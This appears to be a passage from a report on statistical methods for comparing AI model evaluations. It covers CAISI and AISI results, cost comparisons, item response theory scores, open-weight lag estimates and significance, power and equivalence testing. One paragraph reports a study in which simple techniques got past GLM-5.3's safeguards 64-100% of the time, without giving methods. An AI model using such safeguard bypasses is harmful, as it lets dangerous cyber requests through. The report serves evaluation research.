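A stated rule is better than an unexplained choice, but this one could exclude a model with a high price per token that would have been cheaper overall because it needs few tokens. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failures. The comparison omits both benchmarks that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated. PortBench's continuous scoring did not fit the cost method, and the GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, had technical problems.

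The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which performs similarly on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about 45 times less. GPT-5.4 mini is the right reference for a buyer who wants the cheapest model of roughly this ability, but Opus 4.5 better shows how quickly the price of a given level of hacking ability has fallen.

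### Committing to the tests in advance

The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of reference models. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's suite put it well below Opus 4.6. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results.

Such a commitment prevents a tester from dropping benchmarks on which the model it disfavors wins. It would be more convincing with a dated public record, which CAISI did not cite. It also applies only to the suite as a whole, not to the choice of results in a chart. CAISI's chart comparing the two sets of benchmarks shows only those in its suite on which DeepSeek lagged. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks in the full table.

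CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 adds ExploitBench to the suite and drops ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, its widest gap with that model. The July aggregate uses 15 benchmarks, nine current and six older. None of them is in the abstract reasoning domain, which made up a fifth of the total in May. Tests have to change as models outgrow them, but these changes mean that the aggregate results in the two reports are not directly comparable.

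### Treating every model alike

Equal treatment can mean giving every model identical conditions or giving each one the set-up that suits it best. CAISI used the same agent software and token budgets for every model, but ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5–10%.

The reference models probably did not get that prompt. Every score that appears in both the May and July reports for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matches to the nearest percentage point, so CAISI evidently reused results from before GLM-5.2 came out in June. Reusing results saves money, and the other models may not have needed help formatting their answers. But GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek by only 1.5 points on OTIS-AIME and 2.1 on SMT, less than the gain from the prompt.

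A bigger problem is that CAISI tested the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. These are protections around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. All models kept the refusals that their developers had trained into them. As in AISI's Zero Energy tests, this setup is suitable for measuring ability but not for estimating what the public can do with the released products.

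In a comparison with open-weight models, these safeguards restrict only the public versions of the American models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. CAISI tested the public versions on ten ExploitBench tasks, but it reported how many messages each model completed before being blocked or refusing, not how often it succeeded. GLM-5.2 never refused. For an attacker without special access, the gap in ability on such tasks could be much smaller than the gap in capability scores, or even reversed.

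Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison covers the models as people would encounter them, but it needs an outside check because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

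### Developers' comparison tables

When developers announce a model, they often print rivals' published scores beside their own results instead of testing the rival models themselves, which mixes test conditions. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. A developer that copied CAISI's score for a rival and ran its own model with a more generous set-up would gain points even if its model were no better.

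The bias can also favour the rival. A rival's published score usually comes from engineers who know that model well and have tuned the software to it. A competitor who reran the test might get a lower score because they put in less effort. Copying the published score avoids that problem, but the best solution is to print both the published and rerun scores, with the conditions for each.

In its July report, CAISI usefully printed Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding ability next to its own findings. It disputed the comparison with Claude Opus but agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. In the sections on hacking, agent security and safeguards, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results, so readers can see which tests the developer left out of its announcement.

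### How CAISI turns many benchmarks into one score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess ratings. One unit of θ is about 174 points. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

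The May scores imply these chances on a task with a difficulty of 800:

| Model | CAISI's score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

The ± values are 95% intervals. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart. If the errors in their scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is ± √(28² + 46²), or ± 54, which gives a range of −3 to 105 points. This range includes zero, so the scores do not establish which model is more capable, and CAISI accurately calls them "similar".

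However, the errors may not be independent, because both scores depend on the same estimates of task difficulty. An error that shifts both scores equally does not affect the difference between them. A correlation of only 0.12 between the two errors would narrow the interval enough to put DeepSeek ahead. CAISI could settle this by publishing an interval for the difference.

GPT-5.4 mini also has no score for ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in CAISI's main table. The missing score may partly explain why its interval is wider. It could also make the model look better than it should in comparison with DeepSeek, whose aggregate includes a poor result on that test.

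A single ability score lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, and it accounts for how hard each task is. The statistical model behind the score also produced DeepSeek's estimated 32% on CTF-Archive, so that figure is partly a prediction from DeepSeek's other results and should not count as separate evidence for them.

The method's main assumption is that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a more capable model has a better chance at every task. If so, Opus 4.6, whose aggregate score is 199 points higher than DeepSeek's, should beat it on every benchmark, apart from chance. Yet DeepSeek scored higher on four of nine, by one to five points. Some of those leads may be luck, but Opus led by 16 points on PortBench and 14 on CTF-Archive. The two models seem to have different strengths, and the aggregate depends on how much each type of task counts. CAISI weighted its five domains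 equally. A university that mainly wanted help with mathematics and science could reasonably weight them differently and find the two models about equal.

### Months behind

Many readers find "eight months behind" easier to understand than "199 points lower". CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind because it performed similarly to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own data, the lag was about two months. That July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

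| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's data, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks; cyber separately | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; cyber ranges | 4 months; just under 7 months |
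| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The July figures for CAISI come from the release dates of the models it considered similar, GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 for cyber.

CAISI gave no interval for its eight-month estimate, but its scores allow a rough calculation. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 in August 2025, the frontier rose by 199 points in the six months to the release of Opus 4.6, or 33 points a month. A 28-point error in DeepSeek's score therefore equals a little under a month of progress. Combining this with a similar error in GPT-5's score would give a little over a month, so chance error can't explain the difference between two months and eight.

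The choice of tests explains much more. Developers can train on material that resembles public benchmarks, but CAISI's suite includes private ones. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models push harder for high scores on public ones. Epoch AI therefore expects its own estimate to understate the gap.

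The result also depends on the type of skill tested. AISI's "four to seven months" combines two separate results and is not a confidence interval. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also says that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The matches held up when AISI reran the comparison with all 96 short tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task.

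Epoch AI's cyber estimate concerns a later model, Mythos Preview, and uses different tests. Its index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index. After a jump like that, the gap in months between open-weight models and the leading model can grow even if open-weight models keep improving at their usual speed.

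Testers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index when it appeared on 20 April 2026. That put it above GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months earlier, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Its lag is therefore more than eight months if measured from the model it had passed, or five months if measured from the one it had not yet reached. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 uses the first method, and Raschka uses the second.

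Epoch AI's method of allowing for chance shortens its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It refitted its index to many resampled sets of scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months, compared with six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate.

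The four-month figure indicates how soon the open-weight model might plausibly have caught up. It is not an estimate of the most likely lag, because the rule gives a shorter lag when results are more uncertain. If the tests were very noisy, no closed model would be significantly better and the lag would fall towards zero. A cautious defender may still prefer this figure, since it is safer to assume that attackers will get a capability early.

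The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score and the score it matched were unchanged. A lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's figures have no error estimate, and giving them in exact days makes them look more certain than they are. The release dates are exact, but a small error in a score could match the model to a different rival and change the lag by weeks.

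All these lags describe the past, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so it lagged by about four or five months, depending on which date is used. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

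### A band around the trend

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 draws a straight trend line for each country and shades a region around it. The lines use only frontier models from o1 onwards. CAISI defines a frontier model as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country.

The shading is a 95% Working–Hotelling band. An ordinary 95% band around a fitted line is valid for one date chosen in advance. A reader who looks along the whole line has many chances to find a date where the band misses the true value. The Working–Hotelling band is wide enough to contain the entire true line in 95% of repetitions. At each date, it extends this far above and below the fitted line:

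√(2F) × standard error of the line at that date

F comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of models. With ten models, √(2F) is 2.99, whereas the multiplier for an ordinary band is 2.31. Both types of band are widest at the ends of the line, so the trend is least certain for the newest models.

The band is an improvement on the May chart, whose description mentions error bars and trend lines but no band. It shows how much the slope and height of each line could change. The lag is the horizontal distance between two uncertain lines, so it needs its own interval, which the band does not directly give. In an invented example, the American line is 400 points above the Chinese line and rises by 50 points a month, so the lag is eight months. If the gap could be 340 to 460 points and the slope 42 to 58 points a month, the extreme combinations give lags of about 6 and 11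 months.

The band also assumes that progress follows a straight line and that models scatter around it independently. CAISI's definition of a frontier model makes this doubtful. Like AISI's step lines, it tends to select models that scored high by luck, and it requires each frontier model to beat the one before it. The points therefore tend to look more orderly than actual progress, which probably makes the band too narrow.

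### Objections to CAISI's comparison

DeepSeek's results are the most direct challenge to CAISI's eight-month estimate. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report, so CAISI's broader suite deserves more weight. Still, a programmer whose work resembles those public benchmarks may find V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI's average suggests.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection, which applies to any long trend line. They argue that it is a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". CAISI's method partly answers this because it can connect old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, so recent models don't have to be run on obsolete benchmarks. But the method assumes that a task's difficulty never changes. If developers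 start to train on a certain kind of problem, those tasks become easier for later models, and the method counts this as a gain in general ability.

CAISI also has political reasons to prefer references and tests that make American models look good. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In the announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's headline included the words "Shortcomings and Risks".

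Simple bias does not explain CAISI's published results. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American reference, reversing its finding from the previous September. Its July estimate for hacking also agrees with British results from different tasks. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI matched it to the same model on short hacking tasks. The two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent, but the agreement makes the four-month figure for those skills more credible than either result alone would.

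## How to tell whether two models really differ

Running a reference model on the same test removes much of the systematic error from a comparison. Chance error remains, so readers still need to check whether two equally good models could easily have produced the gap in scores.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Many readers conclude that two models are equal if their error bars overlap. ISED applies a version of this rule to two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their 95% intervals, 74% to 89% and 79% to 92%, overlap, so ISED says there might be no statistical reason to believe that one model is better.

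The conclusion is right for those scores, but the rule is unreliable. When two scores have independent errors, the errors sometimes cancel, so the standard error of the difference is less than the sum of the two:

error of the difference = √(error of A² + error of B²)

If two models' scores have the same standard error, the difference between the scores has a standard error 1.41 times as large. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that two equally good models would score at least that far apart, is below 0.05. A gap of 2.77 times one model's standard error meets that threshold, but the two 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92 times, where the p-value is below 0.006.

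In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, that model solved 39.3% ± 2.9 of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% ± 3.0. The 95% intervals overlap between 42.5% and 45%, but the difference is still statistically significant: the gap is 9.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, which gives p = 0.03. Scientists also commonly make the mistake of assuming that overlapping intervals mean there is no significant difference. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority misread a chart of this kind, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among false interpretations.

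With bars of one standard error, the rule fails in the opposite direction, because the bars stop overlapping at a gap of 2 standard errors, where p is still 0.16. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a better rule of thumb, a gap of about 3 standard errors. US AISI and UK AISI's report on o1 describes the model as "within margin of error" of the best reference models on the British challenges because those models' scores fall inside o1's one-standard-error bars. A score outside such bars doesn't show that the models differ, since the scores of two equally good models with independent errors would fall outside each other's bars about 48% of the time.

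### Comparing the models task by task

All these rules treat the two scores as if the models had taken different tests. When both models take the same test, an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so most of that error cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task.

If both models solve a task, or both fail it, the difference on that task is 0. Suppose x tasks are solved only by the first model and y only by the second, out of N. The differences are then +1 on x tasks, −1 on y tasks and 0 on the rest. Their average, (x − y) ÷ N, is the gap between the two scores. Their squares average (x + y) ÷ N. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by N − 1 gives the variance of the mean, so

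paired error = √( [ (x + y) ÷ N − ((x − y) ÷ N)² ] ÷ (N − 1) )

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten runs, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14. Their standard errors are 8.0 and 7.6 percentage points, so an unpaired comparison gives a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 11.0 points. But o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, including all 14 that Sonnet solved, so x = 4 and y = 0. The paired standard error is √((0.1 − 0.01) ÷ 39), or 4.8 points.

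Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only the two standard errors and the correlation ρ between the models' results:

paired error² = error of A² + error of B² − 2ρ × error of A × error of B

The correlation (ρ) between o1's and Sonnet's scores on the same questions is 0.81, so pairing removes more than half of the standard error. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs.

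### Why four differing tasks are too few

The paired error gives o1's lead a 95% interval of 0.6 to 19.4 points, which just excludes zero. But that interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, and the models disagree on only four tasks. An exact version of McNemar's test avoids the approximation. It ignores the 36 tasks on which the models agree and treats each of the other four as a coin toss. If the models were equally likely to win a disagreement, o1 would win all four 1 time in 16. Sonnet would also win all four 1 time in 16, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

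The unpaired error of 11.0 describes how much the gap would vary if each model faced its own random set of 40 challenges, but here both faced the same set. The paired error describes how much the gap would vary if both faced the same new set. The exact test measures only how surprising a 4–0 split would be if the models were equally good, and it would not be very surprising. The exact test is the safest of the three for counts this small.

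The exact test may be a little too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it overly conservative and recommended a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed result. This version gives a p-value of 0.06 for o1 and Sonnet. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian method that uses all four counts (tasks solved by both models, by only one or the other, and by neither). A simpler Bayesian calculation uses only the disagreements and starts by assuming that all win rates are equally likely. After a 4–0 split, it gives a 97% probability that o1 would win most disagreements on similar tasks. The results therefore favour o1 but are not conclusive.

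The same calculation for all four reference models shows how much depends on the few tasks that differ:

| Compared with o1 (18 solved) | Solved | Solved only by o1 | Gap (points) | Unpaired error | Paired error | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 14 | 4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 0.125 |
| o1-preview | 14 | 4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 0.125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 13 | 5 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 0.063 |
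| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

Comparing the models item by item changes the conclusion about GPT-4o. The two models' 95% intervals overlap and the unpaired p-value is 0.10, but their results differed on seven items and all seven favored the same model, which is hard to attribute to luck.

On Cybench, all five models solved 11 of the 40 challenges, and none of them solved another 22. Only the remaining seven can show a difference between any two of the models on pass@10. If two models disagree on five or fewer challenges, the exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level even if the same model solves all of them, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five disagreements is 2/32, or about 0.063.

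Success rates don't help much here, even though they use more of the data than pass@10. O1 leads the newer Sonnet by 4.7 points, and a single cryptography challenge called Permuted accounts for 2.5 of those points. O1 solved it in all ten runs and no other model solved it once, so o1 is better at Permuted. Whether it is better at cryptography in general depends on how many other challenges resemble Permuted, which we can't learn by repeating the ten runs.

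The British half of the report used different challenges and slightly different agents. There, the newer Sonnet beat o1 on the easiest challenges. It also solved at least two vulnerability challenges that o1 failed in every attempt, and o1 was never the only model to solve a vulnerability challenge. Together, the two halves give little reason to rank o1 above Sonnet at hacking.

A small test can still show clearly that two models differ. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. If Kimi K3 were compared with a model that succeeded on exactly 20, the other model would have done better on all 20 tasks where their results differed, and p would be about 0.000002.

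### Statistical power

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose one model can solve every challenge a second model can, plus another 10% of all challenges. In a set of 40 challenges, the models must disagree on at least six for the exact test to show significance at the 5% level, which would happen only 21% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% power would take about 80 challenges.

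The smaller the gap between two models, the more questions it takes to detect. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no randomness between runs. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power then takes 969 questions. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a 1.5-point gap would take about four times as many.

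A test with low power also exaggerates the differences it detects. In the 40-challenge example, the six disagreements needed for significance mean a measured gap of at least 15 points, although the true gap is 10, so every significant result would overstate the difference by at least half. Jarmak describes a related case from Jarmak's own evaluation tool. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, entirely because of a 0.300 gap on one task. When Jarmak ran everything three times, that gap vanished and the overall lead fell to 0.0035.

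Jarmak also warns against calculating statistical power from the gap a test found, since this mostly restates the p-value. Testers should instead calculate it from the smallest difference that would change a decision, and choose that difference before running anything.

### Three completions against six

Pairing does not help on a cyber range, because every run attempts the same task. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the earlier version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs. AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

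Fisher's exact test suits this kind of result. In each comparison, nine of the 20 runs succeeded, six by the newer Mythos Preview and three by the other model. If the two models were equally good, any nine of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successes, and a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor or than GPT-5.5. Against 3 of 10, a score of 8 of 10 would not be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), but 9 of 10 would be (p = 0.02).

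If ten runs of each model show no significant difference, that is weak evidence that nothing improved. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time.

AISI had further evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier version had failed ten runs there, an exact test combining both ranges would give p = 0.07, which is not conclusive but is much stronger evidence than either range provides alone.

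The number of steps completed could add more information, because it distinguishes a run that stalls at step 5 from one that stalls at step 30. The unit of analysis must still be the run, since the 32 steps of one attack depend on each other. The published figures for the earlier version imply a standard deviation of at least 6.9 steps between runs. If the newer version varied as much, it would need to average about 28.5 steps, up from 22, for the improvement to be statistically significant. A reader who had the step count for every run could test the difference properly with a permutation test, which shuffles the runs between the two models many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

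### Reading the GLM-5.2 results

CAISI printed a standard error beside most scores in its GLM-5.2 report, so readers can check whether a gap between two models could be due to chance. The table below compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8. It uses the unpaired standard error of the difference because the report doesn't include how often the two models got different results on the same task.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 minus Opus 4.8 (points) | Unpaired error | Gap ÷ error |
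|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | −16.7 | 1.4 | 11.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | −11.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| PortBench | −19.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| CTF-Archive | −9.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| FrontierScience | −5.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| SMT | +2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME | +1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| PUMaC | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Opus 4.8 is clearly better at the hacking and programming tests. The printed errors for ExploitBench are probably too small, because they seem to have been calculated as if related flags were independent. But even if the true errors were four times as large, Opus 4.8's lead on that benchmark would be about three times the error of the difference. The 2.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 there is less certain, since it is only 1.7 times the error of the difference even using the printed errors.

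GLM-5.2 does not differ significantly from any of the four other models on GPQA-Diamond or the three mathematics tests. Its leads over Opus 4.8 on two of the mathematics tests are also smaller than the boost it gets from its developer's prompt.

A paired test could change some of these verdicts. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% (201 of 285 challenges) and Mythos Preview 65.6% (187). The unpaired p-value is 0.21. The paired p-value depends on how many challenges only one of the two models solved. That number could be anything from 14 to 182, and nobody outside CAISI knows it. The p-value would be 0.0001 with 14 such challenges and about 0.3 with 182. GPT-5.5's lead is significant if there were about 40 or fewer.

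Readers in this position can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one run per question, the paired error was usually about the same as the standard error of either model's own score. On CTF-Archive that would be about 2.8 points, and p for GPT-5.5's lead would be roughly 0.08. The rule is only a guide, and for o1 and Sonnet on Cybench it would have predicted 8 points. The paired error there was 4.8, because ten attempts at each challenge had already removed much of the randomness. Wang also didn't adjust for related questions.

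### Scores near the ceiling

All five models scored at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond and at least 95% on the mathematics tests. When scores are this high, a real difference in ability can produce only a small difference in score. On CAISI's aggregate scale, a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by 3.2. With that lead, the stronger model solves 76% of the tasks when the weaker one solves 50%, but 99% when the weaker one solves 97%.

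The standard error also shrinks near 100%, but by a smaller factor than the gap. With 200 tasks of equal difficulty, the 26-point gap is 5.6 times its unpaired standard error, while the 2-point gap is only 1.4 times its own. A significance test would almost always detect the 26-point gap and usually miss the 2-point gap, although the difference in ability is the same.

A finding of "no significant difference" on a saturated test is therefore almost no evidence that two models are equally able. ISED recommends reporting how closely models' scores cluster on a benchmark so that readers can recognise the problem. Tests that are too hard have the same weakness. For example, no model solved 22 of the Cybench challenges, so those challenges don't help distinguish between the models. The most informative tasks are those that one model usually solves and the other usually doesn't.

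Perfect scores need particular care. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1 ± 1.2, so the gap appears to be 2.4 times its error. But 97.1% is consistent with six wrong answers in 210, on at most six of the 30 problems. If two of those answers were on the same problem, the models would differ on at most five problems, too few for an exact test to find a significant difference at the 5% level.

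### Many comparisons at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared significantly different 19% of the time. If the six tests had been independent, that figure would have been 26%.

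The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It brought the false alarm rate down to about 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, but only three differences remained significant after the correction. One of the three was borderline enough to lose significance under another reasonable method. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if it finds a difference.

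CAISI's scores for five models on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests allow 40 comparisons, ten pairs of models on each test. Five of the differences are significant at the 5% level in an unpaired analysis, and GPT-5.5 leads in all five. Chance alone would produce about two. None of the five is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 40. GPT-5.5 may well be the best of these models at mathematics and science, since it had the top score on three of the four tests, but quoting the p-value for just one of the five leads would overstate the evidence.

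The correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. To say that o1 beat at least one of its four reference models on Cybench, a tester should multiply the smallest p-value by four, which turns 0.016 into 0.06. To say that o1 beat all four, a tester needs no correction, because every comparison already has to be significant on its own. The results don't support this second claim, because the largest p-value is 0.125.

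Choosing the best reference model after seeing the scores slightly biases the comparison against the new model. The o1 summary compares o1 with "the best reference model" on each test. If four reference models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest scorer will on average score about one standard error above its true ability, or 7 to 8 points on Cybench. Using the same tasks for every model reduces this bias to about 3.5 points if the correlation between models is 0.8. The bias weakens claims that a model has not advanced beyond existing ones, but not claims that it has.

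The best reference model can also change from test to test, so the tester ends up comparing the new model with a composite of several models, which nobody can use. A tester can avoid both problems by naming one main reference model in advance and reporting the others as secondary.

Selecting results for the new model is worse, because the bias then favours the claim the developer wants to make. A company that tries 20 benchmarks and announces the one with the largest lead should expect a significant result even if its model is no better than the old one. Readers can correct for this selection only if they know about the other 19 benchmarks.

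### What "similar" has to mean

CAISI described GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, but didn't say how large a difference would still count as "similar". Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show that two models are similar, because a small enough test will fail to find one between almost any two models.

An equivalence test assumes that two models differ by a meaningful amount unless there is evidence against it. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out a difference below minus the margin. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

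In CAISI's results, whether two models count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are 0.5 points apart on GPQA-Diamond, with an unpaired 90% interval from −4.2 to +5.2, so they can be called equivalent to within 6 points but not to within 5. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 2.1 points apart on PortBench, but the interval runs from −13.7 to +9.5. Neither gap is significant, but the second pair could differ by more than twice as much as the first.

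Testers rarely state a margin, at least for compressed models. Developers compress models by storing their parameters less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run, and often announce that quality is unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. When CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, it reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA-Diamond and another test to verify that compression did not "significantly degrade performance". The standard error on GPQA-Diamond was 2 points, so that check could easily miss a loss of 3 points. Running both versions on the same questions would be more sensitive, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact one-sided McNemar's test for this purpose.

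Singh also estimates how many questions an equivalence test needs if two models truly have the same success rate. With d as the share of questions on which only one model is right and m as the margin, the formula is

number of questions = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. At that rate, the formula requires 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 percentage points. Singh intends this to provide 80% power, but the actual power is about 60%, because an equivalence test can fail in either direction and the 0.842 allows for sampling error in only one. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores 80% power and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions. Frontier models from different companies probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would require even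 more questions.

Few tests of frontier models are that large, so testers usually have to accept wider margins. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance for 635 paired results. One of its systems was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper claims near-parity with Opus rather than a match.

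A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. Four had significantly different success rates in the two languages, with gaps of up to 4.8 percentage points, but all 12 were equivalent within the chosen margin of 10 points. That margin matched the tolerance the benchmark already used for its difficulty levels. It would be far too wide for deciding whether a new model has made hacking easier, because a 10-point gain there might matter a great deal.

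Equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour either. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

### What a report has to print

Error bars on individual scores allow only the unpaired comparison. The other checks need a few more numbers:

| Check | What the report has to print |
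|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison | Both scores, with the type and size of each error bar |
| Paired comparison | The difference with its own error, or the correlation between the models' results |
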